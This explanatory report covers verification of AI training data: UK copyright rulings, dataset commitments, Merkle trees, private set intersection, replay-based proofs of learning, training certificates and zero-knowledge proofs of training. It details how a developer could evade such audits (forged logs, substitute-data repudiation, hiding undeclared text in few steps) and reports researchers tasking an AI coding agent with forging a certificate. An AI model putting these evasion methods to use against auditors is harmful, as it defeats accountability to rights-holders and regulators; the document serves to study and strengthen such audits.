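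A week before the OpenAI ruling, the High Court in London reached a different result in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty, a photo agency, accused Stability of using its pictures to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its main claim about training because it had no evidence that it took place in the United Kingdom, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. It still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country.

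Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025) explains that Getty argued the weights were an infringing copy if making them would have infringed copyright in the UK. Getty did not try to show that the weights contained its photographs. The judge rejected the argument, holding that an infringing copy must actually be a copy. The London and Munich rulings don't conflict over what verbatim reproduction proves, because the London court had no evidence about the photographs comparable to the recited lyrics in the Munich case. The rulings also show that a data owner can establish an inclusion claim and still lose on copyright.

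Some of Stable Diffusion's images did, however, contain versions of the "iStock" and "Getty Images" watermarks, and Getty won a narrow victory on trade marks because of them, as the law firm CMS reports. A watermark in a generated image is good evidence that the training data included watermarked pictures, but it doesn't identify any particular photograph.

The judge allowed Getty to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", an issue she said had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (Tobitt, 2025, *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is ‘damp squib’*). The case was due before the Court of Appeal in 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*). The appeal cannot decide whether training on the photographs in the UK would have been lawful, because Getty had withdrawn its claim about training.

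## Cryptographic commitments to a dataset

The tests so far all look for traces of a text in the finished model. A developer can also create evidence at the time of training by publishing a *commitment*, a short value that binds it to one dataset without revealing the data. If someone sues years later, the developer can prove whether the dataset contains a certain novel, and cannot substitute a different dataset without being detected.

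### Hashes and commitments

Most commitments use a *hash function*, a program that turns any file into a short number called its hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 32-byte hash whatever the file's size. The same file always has the same hash, but changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash, or to recover a file from its hash except by guessing.

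A developer could commit to a file by publishing its hash, but anyone who guessed the file could then confirm the guess. To prevent this, it adds a *salt*, a long random number that it keeps secret:

C = H(salt, file)

To open the commitment, the developer reveals the salt and the file, and the verifier recalculates C. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026) compares a commitment to a sealed envelope. As Balan and colleagues define these properties, a commitment must be *hiding*, so that it reveals nothing about the contents, and *binding*, so that the developer cannot open it to different contents. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) explains that the salt makes this commitment hiding. The commitment is binding because it is hard to find two inputs with the same hash.

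### A Merkle tree over four documents

If a developer hashed its whole dataset as one file, it would have to reveal everything to prove anything. A *Merkle tree* lets it open one document at a time. To build one by hand, suppose that documents A, B, C and D have the two-digit hashes 17, 42, 88 and 05, and combine two hashes by this rule:

h(left, right) = the last two digits of 3 × left + 7 × right

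| Hashes combined | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 × 17 + 7 × 42 = 345 | 45 |
| C and D | 3 × 88 + 7 × 5 = 299 | 99 |
| The two results | 3 × 45 + 7 × 99 = 828 | 28 |

The developer publishes only the last number, 28, which is the *root* of the tree. To prove that C is in the dataset, the developer reveals C and the numbers 05 and 45. The verifier hashes C to get 88, combines that with 05 to get 99, and combines 45 with 99 to get 28, which matches the root. If the developer had substituted a document with the hash 89, the verifier would have gotten 49 instead of 28. Cheating would be easy with a rule this simple, but not with SHA-256.

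Doubling the number of documents in a Merkle tree adds one hash to each proof that a document belongs to it. A billion is about 2³⁰, so a proof for a tree of a billion documents needs about 30 hashes. At 32 bytes per hash, that is about 960 bytes. If every document has its own salt, the proof reveals nothing about the other documents, a property that *Trust but Verify* (2021) describes.

### Proofs of absence

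This tree can't show that a novel is missing, because the novel could be in any position that the developer hasn't opened. One solution is to sort the documents by hash, which gives 05, 17, 42, 88 in the example. A novel with the hash 60 would have to come between 42 and 88. The developer proves that those two are in the third and fourth positions, which leaves no room for the novel. For a billion documents, the two proofs together take less than two kilobytes.

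The verifier must know that the whole tree is sorted, or the developer could hide the novel by placing it out of order. The proof also reveals two neighbouring hashes, which can't have secret salts of their own because the novelist has to know where her book would belong. Silvio Micali, Michael Rabin and Joe Kilian devised *zero-knowledge sets*, which avoid these problems. A document's hash determines its position in an enormous, mostly empty tree, and salted commitments hide which positions are filled. The developer can open any one position to show whether it is filled or empty without revealing anything about the rest.

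Merkle-tree proofs that an item is in or absent from a dataset take little computation to check. Sun and Zhang (2023), in *PoT*, tested them on a training set of 50,000 small images. With SHA-256, verifying that 1,000 images were absent took 0.05 seconds, and verifying that 1,000 others were present took 17 seconds.

### What a timestamp adds

A commitment doesn't show when the developer made it. After a lawsuit begins, a developer could build a new tree without the disputed novel and claim that it dates from before training. To rule this out, the developer has to publish the root in advance, in a record it cannot change later. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) suggests an append-only log, where people can add entries but not alter old ones, such as a blockchain or the public logs of website security certificates. The timestamp proves that the root existed by a certain date, but not that the developer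 trained on the dataset behind it.

### What a hash gives away

If a developer publishes an unsalted hash of every document in its dataset, the novelist can hash her e-book and look for a match without the developer's permission or an expert's help. A match would be close to conclusive evidence that the dataset contains her e-book.

But anyone else can do the same. A rival could hash millions of web pages and books to map the developer's sources, which is the information xAI claimed as a trade secret. A law firm could test a publisher's entire catalogue in search of clients. Secret salts prevent this, so developers have reason to prefer them, but they also keep the novelist from learning anything unless the developer cooperates or a court compels it to.

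Unsalted hashes also do little to protect personal data. There are only a billion possible nine-digit Social Security numbers, and an ordinary computer can hash them all in minutes.

### Private set intersection

*Private set intersection* (PSI) is a compromise between publishing hashes and keeping them secret. It lets a publisher and a developer learn which documents they both hold and nothing else, except usually the size of each other's collection. *Efficient Fuzzy Private Set Intersection from Secret-shared OPRF* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists checking passwords against known breaches among the existing uses of PSI.

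In one classic version, each party turns its documents into numbers by hashing them. The publisher raises its numbers to a secret power *a*, and the developer raises its own to a secret power *b*, both keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime. They exchange the results, and each raises the other's numbers to its own secret power. The order makes no difference:

(xᵃ)ᵇ = (xᵇ)ᵃ

A document that both hold therefore becomes the same number on both sides. For example, suppose the prime is 23, the novel's number is 2, and the secret powers are 3 for the publisher and 5 for the developer. The publisher sends 8, which the developer turns into 16, and the developer sends 9, which the publisher also turns into 16. Neither can test guesses about the other's remaining documents without knowing the other's secret power.

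Private set intersection (PSI) is fast enough for large collections. According to Sharma, the best protocols can compare two sets of a million items in under six seconds over an ordinary network connection.

The result of private set intersection (PSI) is reliable only if both parties enter honest inputs. A developer could leave out the disputed novels unless the protocol also checks its input against an earlier commitment. A publisher could enter books it doesn't own to learn more about the developer's data. To prevent this, Francesca Falzon and Evangelia Anna Markatou proposed a version in which a judge first certifies the publisher's list. Sharma's main objection is that PSI produces no proof that a third party, such as a regulator investigating months later, could check.

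### Near-copies

Exact hashes miss any copy that differs by even one character. The developer's copy of a novel might have different quotation marks, a scanning error or a pirate site's name on the first page, and the novelist's search would then find nothing.

Developers face the same problem when they remove duplicates from their own data. *Granite Code Models* (2024) reports that IBM first deleted files with identical SHA-256 hashes and then needed a second, fuzzy method for files with slight variations. This method treats each document as a set of short sequences, for instance of three words, and measures how many two documents share. For sets *A* and *B*, the *Jaccard similarity* is

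J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A passage of 100 words contains 98 three-word sequences. Changing one word in the middle replaces three of them. The two versions then share 95 of the 101 sequences found in either, a similarity of 0.94, but their SHA-256 hashes show no similarity.

*MinHash* estimates this similarity from a short summary of each document. The program hashes every sequence in a document and keeps only the smallest hash. The chance that two documents have the same smallest hash equals J, so the program repeats this with many hash functions and estimates J from the fraction that match. IBM treated files as duplicates at a similarity of 0.7, while *Towards EnergyGPT* (2025) used 0.8. In a lawsuit, the parties would have to agree on a cut-off, and a fuzzy match would bring back the possibility of false positives.

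Comparing whole documents also misses excerpts. If a website posts one of a novel's 20 chapters, the chapter's similarity to the novel is only about 0.05. *Data Portraits* (2023) instead records hashes of short pieces of text in a *Bloom filter*, a compact table that occasionally reports a false match but never misses a recorded piece. The paper applied this method to the Pile and found signs that the dataset included files from the Linguistic Data Consortium, whose licences typically forbid redistribution.

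Fuzzy matching can also be done privately with *fuzzy PSI*, in which one party learns which of the other's items lie within a chosen distance of its own. Yang and colleagues' protocol is 9 to 80 times faster than one leading protocol, but it assumes that every item differs clearly from all others in the same set on at least one measurement. Web data full of near-duplicates would probably violate that assumption. The documents would also have to be converted into lists of numbers first. *xDup* (2026), which helps humanitarian organisations find people who have registered twice, does something similar by turning each record into a string of bits, so that records of the same person differ in only a few places.

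Cryptographic commitments don't handle translations or thorough paraphrases well. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls membership in a dataset "an inherently fuzzy concept" and suggests that cryptography may mainly suit information with only one possible form, such as metadata and the times of training runs. A developer could use a sorted tree to prove that its dataset lacks a particular laboratory manual, but not that the dataset contains no hazardous biology.

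### What a commitment leaves open

A commitment to a dataset does not prove that a model was trained on it. A developer could commit to a collection of Wikipedia pages and train its model on pirated novels. The commitment would still be valid, as would every proof that a novel is absent from the collection. The verifier needs further evidence that the model's weights came from training on the committed data. That evidence might come from repeating parts of the training, a zero-knowledge proof or trusted hardware.

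Adding more information to the tree doesn't solve this, because the developer supplies that information. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) includes each document's source and licence in its hash, which prevents the developer from changing them later but doesn't show that they were correct in the first place.

The developer may also have committed to only part of its data. It might have trained on everything in the tree plus another million books, so a commitment alone can't prove that the dataset is complete. Sun and Zhang rely on a trusted verifier, such as a government agency, to check the training and endorse the dataset and weights before data owners ask about their works. They report 100 percent accuracy, but this measures only how well the proofs match the committed dataset.

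These gaps matter less when a proof goes against the developer's interests. The novelist can usually believe a developer's proof that her book is in its committed dataset, since the developer has little reason to incriminate itself. But a developer that wants credit for training on safety examples could easily commit to examples it never used.

### The Delft protocol

Sharma, in a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, combines several of these tools to investigate a suspected data theft. A bank suspects that a fintech company trained a credit-scoring model on its customer records. Showing the records to an auditor might itself break European data protection law, which limits the purposes for which the bank may use them. The protocol works as follows:

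1. The bank calculates a short commitment to each customer record, puts these commitments in a zero-knowledge set and publishes the root on a public ledger.
2. Before training, the fintech company publishes two sets of commitments to its own table of data, one for each row (a customer) and one for each column (such as age or credit limit).
3. After training, it publishes a proof that it calculated the model's weights correctly from the committed columns.
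4. The bank takes the company's row commitments and gives the auditor a proof for each one that it is, or is not, in the bank's set.

The auditor learns which rows of the company's table match the bank's records, and whether the training proof is valid, without seeing any customer's data. The bank must publish its root before the company publishes its row commitments. Otherwise, a dishonest bank could copy those commitments into its own set and frame the company.

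Sharma tested the matching on tables of 4,096 credit-card customers, with between 5 and 100 percent of the company's rows taken from the bank. The auditor identified every row correctly. Nobody tried to forge a proof, so the test shows only that the software works when everyone follows the rules. Each proof that a row belonged to the bank was about 20 kilobytes and took a few milliseconds to check. The training proof took more computation. With 256 rows and 23 columns, the company needed about three seconds to prove each training step, and the auditor needed about half a second to check it. Sharma estimates that 100 steps on 30,000 rows would take the company about 10 hours. These figures are for linear and logistic regression, which are much simpler than a language model.

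The protocol also assumes, but does not enforce, that the row and column commitments describe the same table. The company could train on stolen records, commit to them in the columns, and commit to legitimate records in the rows, and both of the auditor's checks would succeed. Sharma calls closing this gap the highest priority for future work.

The scheme also requires everyone to trust that nobody kept the secret number used to set up the commitments. The row commitments have no salt, because the bank and the company must get the same value for the same customer. Sharma acknowledges that someone could therefore test guesses about records with few possible values. Because the matching is exact, the company could evade it by adding one dollar to every customer's bill, which would hardly affect the model.

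Finally, the company has to publish its commitments before training. A company that knew its data were stolen would be unlikely to volunteer, so a regulator would probably have to require the protocol.

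## Checking a training run by replaying parts of it

A commitment fixes a dataset but doesn't show that the developer trained the model on it. A verifier can test this by repeating some of the training. She starts from a saved checkpoint and trains on the documents that the developer says came next. If she arrives at the developer's next checkpoint, those documents probably produced the change. This is more direct evidence than she could get from the finished model. *OVIG* (2026) notes that checks on a model's behaviour, or on traces of particular documents, can miss departures from the declared training.

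Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, introduced the idea for another purpose. They wanted the owner of a stolen model to be able to prove that she had trained it, and a company that hires others to train a model to be able to check their work. A *proof of learning* works as follows:

1. During training, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals. It also logs which documents went into each batch, a hash of those documents, and the random seed and other settings.
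2. It encrypts the log for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp.
3. The verifier runs a statistical test to check that the starting weights look random.
4. She picks some of the intervals between checkpoints, asks for the documents, compares them with the hashes and repeats the training steps.

She accepts an interval if her weights *W′* are close enough to the logged weights *W*:

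‖W′ − W‖ ≤ δ

The left side is the distance between the two sets of weights (the square root of the sum of the squared differences), and δ is a tolerance she sets beforehand.

If training started from an existing model instead of random weights, the verifier also needs a log of that model's training. Otherwise a developer could train a model on pirated novels, declare it the starting point, and provide an accurate log of only the later training.

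The verifier sees only the documents in the intervals she replays. If the developer trained on its data once and she replays 1 percent of the run, she sees 1 percent of the data. If the developer made ten passes over the data and she replays a different 1 percent of each, she sees about 10 percent.

### The odds of catching a false step

Call a step false if the developer trained on something other than what it logged. If the verifier replays a random share *p* of the steps, each false step has a chance of 1 − *p* of escaping. With *k* false steps, her chance of catching at least one is

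1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| False steps | Replaying 1% of steps | Replaying 5% of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 500 | 99% | nearly 100% |

Replay is therefore much more likely to catch large frauds than small ones. In the experiment by Choi and colleagues, a novel of 130,000 tokens would fill about a quarter of one batch, so a developer could hide it in a single step with a 1 percent chance of being caught. A thousand novels would fill about 265 such batches, and the chance would rise to 93 percent. With batches of 4 million tokens, though, the thousand novels would fit into 33 steps, and the chance would fall to 28 percent. Spreading the novels over more batches would make the developer more likely to be caught, because a single undeclared page in a batch makes that step false.

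The formula assumes that the developer cannot predict which steps the verifier will replay. Jia and colleagues suggested replaying the steps that change the weights most, reasoning that faked logs tend to contain unusually large jumps. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which applies replay to fine-tuning by outside contractors, also uses measurements from the run to choose what to replay. Targeted replay can find a clumsy cheat faster than random replay, but a developer that knows the selection rule can keep its false steps small.

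### Proof of training data

Choi and colleagues adapted replay to check what data a developer used. They defined a *proof of training data* as any protocol that convinces a verifier which data produced a given set of weights. This is harder than proof of learning, which only has to defeat cheats that cost less than honest training. A developer that wants to hide its use of pirated books might spend as much on concealment as it did on training.

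Their protocol first limits the developer's freedom to invent a false history. It derives the random seed *s* from the data:

s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r)

Here *H* is a hash function, *d*₁ to *d*ₐ are the documents and *r* is a short random number that the developer picks. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing one character in one document gives a new seed and a completely different order. The developer therefore can't choose convenient starting weights. It also can't design documents to push the weights in a chosen direction at a particular moment, because it doesn't know what the weights will be when training reaches each document.

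The researchers also found a cheap test for fake checkpoints. Just after a model trains on a document, it briefly overfits to it, and the effect then fades. They measure this by comparing the document's loss with the average loss on documents that the developer held out of training:

M(d, W) = (average loss on held-out documents) − L(d, W)

If the log is accurate, *M* is usually highest at the first checkpoint after training on the document. If a checkpoint shows no such peak for the documents that supposedly produced it, the verifier marks it for replay. The test needs about four loss calculations for each of 1 percent of the documents, and each calculation takes about a third as much computation as training on the document. The total is 1.3 percent of the computation used in the original training, before any replay. The peak appeared in GPT-2 and in Pythia models with up to a billion weights.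 It was clearer in larger models but weaker near the end of training, when weight updates are small.

Choi and colleagues then tried to cheat their own protocol, using a GPT-2 model and a log of 18 segments of 1,000 steps each:

| Cheat | What the developer does | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Gluing | Joins the start of one run to the end of another, which used undisclosed data | A jump in the weights, and no trace of the earlier documents after the join |
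| Interpolation | Hides the jump behind invented checkpoints that are averages of two real ones | No overfitting to the documents that supposedly came just before |
| Subtraction | Claims documents that it skipped | Too little overfitting to the claimed documents |
| Addition | Trains on extra documents that it doesn't log | An unusually large change in the weights, then a failed replay |

The additions the researchers caught were fairly large. In one segment, they added either 50 percent more text of the same kind or 5 percent more text that was computer code. The overfitting test can't find undeclared documents, but the extra text moved the weights further than usual, so the researchers knew which segment to replay.

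A smaller addition might not change the weights enough to stand out. A developer could also skip some declared documents to make room for the secret ones, or add a little to every segment so that none looks unusual. The verifier then has to rely on replaying segments at random. If the developer puts all its false steps into one of the 18 segments, replaying one segment takes 5.6 percent of the original run's compute and has a 5.6 percent chance of including them. Both figures are the same whether the segment contains one false step or 500, which means that long checkpoint intervals help a developer that concentrates its cheating.

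The protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own training text during training, because no one can hash data that don't exist yet. To reduce what the verifier sees, Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could disclose only hashes and supply the data and weights on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a similar arrangement between states.

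### Training Witnesses

In Choi and colleagues' protocol, the verifier needs complete checkpoints and enough computing power to repeat part of the training. Liu and Sharma (2026) avoid both requirements in *Training Witnesses* by having the developer's own machines do the replay during training. The developer produces a certificate, called a *witness*, that the verifier can check on a single processor core.

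A recording program runs alongside the training software. At each step it does the following:

1. It records a short summary of the weights, a hash of the optimizer's state (the running averages that the training software keeps between steps) and hashes of the batch.
2. The training software performs the step, and the program records summaries of the new weights and optimizer state.
3. The program calculates a random-looking number from everything recorded so far. In 1 percent of cases, the number calls for a replay.
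4. If so, the program repeats the step using the declared training procedure and compares the results.

The developer must commit to a step's result before it can find out whether that step will be replayed. Each record also contains a hash of the previous one and a signature made with a key that the program uses only once, so nobody can change or remove an earlier record without breaking the chain of hashes.

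Hashing billions of weights at every step would be slow, so the program calculates a *sketch*, which consists of weighted sums of each row of weights. For example, if a row contains the weights 3, 1 and 4, and the multipliers are 1, 2 and 3, the sum is 3 + 2 + 12 = 17. Changing any one weight changes the sum, but changing two can leave it at 17, for instance by replacing 3 and 1 with 5 and 0. In general, someone who wants to alter a row without changing its *l* sums must alter at least *l* + 1 weights, which makes spot checks on individual weights more likely to find the tampering.

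The verifier can also use the sketch to connect the certificate to the model, by applying the same sums to the finished weights and looking for the result in the record. To check whether the developer used a certain text, she searches the batch hashes, which cover every run of tokens of a set length. She can find an excerpt, or most of a slightly different edition, but not a paraphrase.

Liu and Sharma prove that the chance of accepting a run with *k* false steps is at most εᵏ, where ε is the highest chance that a single false step goes undetected. Training on undeclared text changes nearly all the weights, so ε is about 1 − *p* and the detection formula applies. The guarantee is far weaker if someone cheats by altering only a few weights in a carefully chosen way. However, in experiments on a model with 100 million weights, the changes the sketch missed had almost no effect on the model's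 predictions.

The proof also assumes that the developer gets only one attempt and that abandoning a run counts as failure. Without these rules, a developer with 100 false steps could expect an unchallenged run in about three tries, and one with 500 false steps in about 150.

The researchers tested the system on models with between 100 million and 2 billion weights. When they replaced, added or removed training text, the detection rates closely matched the theory. The system was nearly certain to detect changes to amounts of text that other studies had found sufficient to poison a model. For the model with 2.02 billion weights, trained on two GPUs (the chips that do most AI training), the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. These are the largest runs on which anyone has shown such a system working with practical overhead, but they are much smaller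 than commercial ones.

The greatest weakness is that the developer being checked controls the computer that runs the recording program. Liu and Sharma hide the program's signing keys in deliberately obscure code, and assume that the developer can't extract the keys or alter the program. They gave an AI coding agent, Kimi K3, a copy of the software and told it to produce a valid certificate for a model trained on undeclared data, but it had not succeeded after eight hours. One failed attempt is weak evidence, and they don't present it as a full security audit. A cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly would remove the need to assume that the developer can't tamper with it, but would slow the system down.

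#### What the verifier must be able to see

The paper says that the system works without disclosing details of the training, but what a certificate can establish depends heavily on what else the developer discloses. Liu and Sharma set this out for three levels of openness:

| What the verifier can examine | Can she check what the training data were? | Can she check that test questions were absent? |
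|---|---|---|
| Training data, training procedure and weights | Yes | Yes |
| Weights and test questions | No | Yes |
| The model's answers through an API | No | No |

The certificate supports both inclusion and exclusion claims only if the verifier sees the training data. If she has only the open weights, it protects against what the paper calls "data inclusion attacks", in which a developer secretly trains on data it hasn't declared, such as the questions in an exam. If she has only API access, it certifies nothing, because she can't apply the sketch to the weights and so can't tell whether the chatbot she is using is the model in the certificate.

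A certificate for a commercial chatbot therefore helps the novelist only if a court gives her expert access to the weights and probably the data as well. The expert could then use the certificate to check that the dataset provided is the one the developer used, which inspecting the data alone can't establish. The certificate still might not rule out secret use of her book, because the book could fit into a single undeclared step.

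Publishing the certificate also reveals something about the data. Anyone who has it can search it for texts they already have, as with unsalted hashes. The project's public website does this automatically by comparing the hashes with known collections. The search hashes are a simple kind chosen for speed, and they don't hide their contents as well as SHA-256 would. A company that considers its sources trade secrets would probably refuse to publish a certificate.

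### Computers that disagree

Two honest runs of the same training step often give slightly different weights because computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because 100.4 rounds down each time. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total of 100.8 rounds up to 101. GPUs split long sums into parts and may combine the parts in a different order each time.

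The verifier therefore has to tolerate small differences, and a dishonest developer may be able to keep its deviations within that tolerance. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured how large the tolerance must be. For a small image model, replaying a step on the same type of GPU gave weights a distance of about 10⁻⁸ from the originals, and a different type gave 10⁻⁷. When they forced the software to add numbers in a fixed order, the difference on the same type of GPU disappeared, but the difference between types grew to 10⁻⁶. A verifier who set her tolerance by testing only her own type of GPU would therefore reject an honest developer that had used another. With bfloat16, a low-precision number format common in training language models, the errors were up to a thousand times larger.

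One solution is to replay the steps on the same type of hardware the developer used, with the order of operations fixed, and accept no difference at all. Liu and Sharma do something similar by replaying each step on the machine that performed it. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) instead gives a method for exact replay on a different type of GPU. The developer calculates with extra precision and rounds the intermediate results, which removes most of the differences. Two GPUs can still round a value in opposite directions when it lies close to a rounding boundary, so the developer logs which way it rounded in those cases and the auditor rounds the same way. The method requires more precise arithmetic than developers normally use.

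### Fake logs

Researchers have repeatedly produced fake logs that pass the original proof-of-learning test. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), Fang, Jia and colleagues, including several of the test's inventors, did so more reliably and with less computation than earlier attackers. They exploited the test's error tolerance and the fact that the verifier replays only some of the steps. They concluded that nobody can design a provably secure version without a better theory of how training behaves, and recommended commitments, particularly to the dataset, as a promising remedy.

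These attacks mostly concern a thief who has a finished model and wants to produce a plausible training history for it with little computation. A developer hiding its data has the real history and needs to change only part of it, but it could exploit the same weaknesses. Choi and colleagues' seed prevents attacks that depend on choosing the starting weights or the order of the data, and unpredictable replays prevent a developer from steering the verifier towards its honest steps. But Choi and colleagues don't claim their protocol is provably secure, and they warn that combinations of cheats might defeat it.

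### Denying use with substitute data

A more fundamental objection is that different data can produce almost the same weights. Thudi, Jia and colleagues raised it in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021), which studies how a company could prove that it had removed someone's data from a model. Each training step depends on the average effect of the documents in a batch. Suppose three documents would move a weight by 3, 4 and 5, for an average of 4. Any other document that would move it by 5 could replace the third, and the log would look just as plausible. A real substitute has to match across all the weights, but only to within the verifier's tolerance. Thudi and colleagues conclude that even a complete record of the checkpoints cannot formally prove that certain data were absent. In their view, a company can credibly claim only that it followed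 a particular procedure, which an auditor must be able to examine.

Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, turned this into a way for a developer to deny having trained on a disputed item. For every batch that contains the item, the developer draws many candidate batches without it and substitutes the one that would have changed the weights in the most similar way. The altered log, called a *proof of repudiation*, purports to show that the developer could have trained the same model without the item. The researchers produced such logs for at least 98.8 percent of the items in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and 87.8 percent of those in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. The method failed for unusual items, which have no close substitutes. A distinctive novel might be harder to replace than a handwritten digit, but the researchers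 didn't test text.

Suliman and colleagues found that these forgeries are usually easy to detect if the verifier sets her tolerance carefully. When the forger had to replace every item in a batch, the error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest error in most settings, and about 100 times in bfloat16. Replacing a single item was easier to hide. In bfloat16, replacing one item in a batch of 100 sometimes produced an error no larger than honest rounding. The forger's success varied greatly over the run and was less likely early in training, when single items still have a strong effect. To deny using a document, the developer would have to succeed every time it appeared. Suliman and colleagues also cite a proof by Baluta and colleagues that existing forgery methods can never match the original weights exactly, so a verifier who can replay training with zero error would catch every forgery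 made with those methods.

This may not hold for large language models. The largest model tested had 5.7 million weights, and the conditions that helped the forger are common in commercial training, where developers often use bfloat16 and a short document makes up a tiny part of a batch. A long novel, however, takes up more of a batch or appears in several, so it requires more substitutions.

The best defence is to make the developer commit to its data and their order before training. A forger chooses substitute data after seeing how the real batch changed the weights, so an earlier commitment would expose the switch. Choi and colleagues' seed, which depends on every document, has the same effect. Without an earlier commitment, the verifier can still check whether the batches look like random draws from the dataset. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) suggests this kind of test for exposing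 forgeries.

Kong and colleagues argue that an accuser could not go to court with a membership test alone, because a repudiation log raises a reasonable doubt. But that standard applies to criminal trials. In an ordinary American copyright suit, the novelist has to show only that the developer more likely than not copied her book. A log showing that the developer could have trained the same model on other books doesn't make it likely that the developer used them instead.

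## Zero-knowledge proofs about training

Replay shows the verifier some of the documents and leaves most of the steps unchecked. A *zero-knowledge proof* could avoid both problems, because it convinces her that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The fintech company in the Delft protocol used one for a small regression model. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) defined the general version, in which the developer commits to a dataset and the finished weights, then proves that running a stated algorithm on that dataset produced those weights.

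The verifier receives the two commitments, the proof and a description of the algorithm, including the model's architecture, the batch size and the number of steps. She doesn't see the documents or the weights. Since the proof covers every step, the developer can't add an undeclared novel to any batch. If the developer also proves that the committed dataset doesn't contain the novel, she knows that this training run did not use it. Among the earlier methods, only replaying the entire run can establish that.

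### Turning a training step into equations

Proof systems work with additions and multiplications of whole numbers, so the developer first has to express the training in that form. The developer multiplies each decimal by a fixed factor and rounds the result to a whole number. With a factor of 1,000, for example, 0.37 becomes 370.

Suppose that a model has a single weight, *w* = 3, and predicts *w* times its input. A training example has the input *x* = 4 and the right answer *y* = 5. The training software adjusts the weight by a tenth of the error times the input:

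| Operation | Equation | With the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Predict | p = w · x | 12 = 3 · 4 |
| Find the error | e = p − y | 7 = 12 − 5 |
| Multiply by the input | g = e · x | 28 = 7 · 4 |
| Divide by 10 and round | 2g + 10 = 20q + r, with 0 ≤ r < 20 | 66 = 20 · 3 + 6 |
| Adjust the weight | w′ = w − q | 0 = 3 − 3 |

Division isn't available, so the developer supplies the quotient *q* and the remainder *r*, and the fourth equation confirms them. This rule comes from *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024). Rounding down would take less computation to prove, but adjustments to weights are small and the rounding errors add up. Rounding to the nearest whole number improved the accuracy of the paper's models by up to 11 percent.

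Neural networks also contain operations such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *zkDL*, have the developer supply the size *m* of each number *z* and its sign *s*, which is 1 for positive and 0 for negative. Two equations then fix the output *a*:

z = m · (2s − 1)  and  a = m · s

For *z* = −3, the developer supplies *m* = 3 and *s* = 0, so the output is 0. The developer must also prove that *m* isn't negative and that *s* is 0 or 1. For more complicated functions, the two sides agree on a public table of inputs and outputs, and the developer proves that each pair it used is in the table.

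Whole-number arithmetic gives the same result on every computer, so the verifier doesn't need the tolerance for rounding errors that complicates replay. But the developer has to train with this arithmetic too, or prove that its approximations stay within agreed limits.

### Checking a huge table at one point

A training run produces too many equations to check individually, and the verifier isn't allowed to see the numbers in them. Many of these systems use *sumcheck*, a method for verifying the total of a large hidden table by testing one random point.

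For example, suppose that the developer has committed to a table with the entries 1, 4, 2 and 6, and claims that they add up to 13. The formula T(x, y) = 1 + x + 3y + xy gives these four entries when *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1. It also gives values for all other numbers, which sumcheck exploits:

1. The developer adds T(x, 0) and T(x, 1) and sends the result, 5 + 3x. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 5 and 8, add up to 13.
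2. She picks a random *x*, say 10, for which the formula gives 35. The developer sends T(10, y), which is 11 + 13y. She checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 11 and 24, add up to 35.
3. She picks a random *y*, say 7, and gets 102. The developer uses its commitment to the table to prove that T(10, 7) is 102.

If the developer had claimed a total of 14, it would have had to send a false formula in the first step. The true and false formulas describe different straight lines, which cross at most once, so they almost certainly disagree at a random *x*. The developer then has to defend another false claim, which eventually fails the check against the commitment. Real systems choose *x* from about 2²⁵⁵ numbers, so the chance of a false claim going undetected is negligible. A table with a billion entries needs only about 30 rounds.

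This method is well suited to matrix multiplication, which consists of sums of products and makes up most of the computation in a neural network. The formulas in the example reveal something about the table, so zero-knowledge versions mask them with random numbers. The developer can also derive the verifier's random choices from a hash of everything the developer has sent so far, which turns the exchange into a file that a judge's expert could check years later.

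### Why training costs more to prove than a query

Answering a query only requires running the model forwards. Training also works backwards through the model to find how each weight should change, which brings the computation per token to about three times as much. A developer proving a training run of a trillion tokens therefore has to prove about three billion times as much computation as it takes to read a query of a thousand tokens.

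Garg and colleagues estimate that proving training with general-purpose systems that produce very short proofs takes at least a thousand times as long as the training itself. Most of these systems also keep a record of the whole computation in memory. An earlier attempt to prove the training of a linear model ran out of memory with 2,000 examples.

Garg and colleagues reduced the memory needed by having the developer simulate several parties who jointly perform the training, each holding only part of the data. The verifier checks a random selection of these simulated parties. Proving a training run that normally takes about one second still took 70 minutes. Most of that time went into checks on the dataset, which the developer could reuse for another model trained on the same data.

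Sun and colleagues made much more progress with neural networks by proving similar operations together. Their treatment of ReLU removes the dependencies between layers, so they can stack the same operation from every layer and from many steps into one large table. This reduced the proving time from 49 seconds per step to less than one. The verifier's work still grows with the length of the run, and at the measured rate, checking 100,000 steps would take about five hours.

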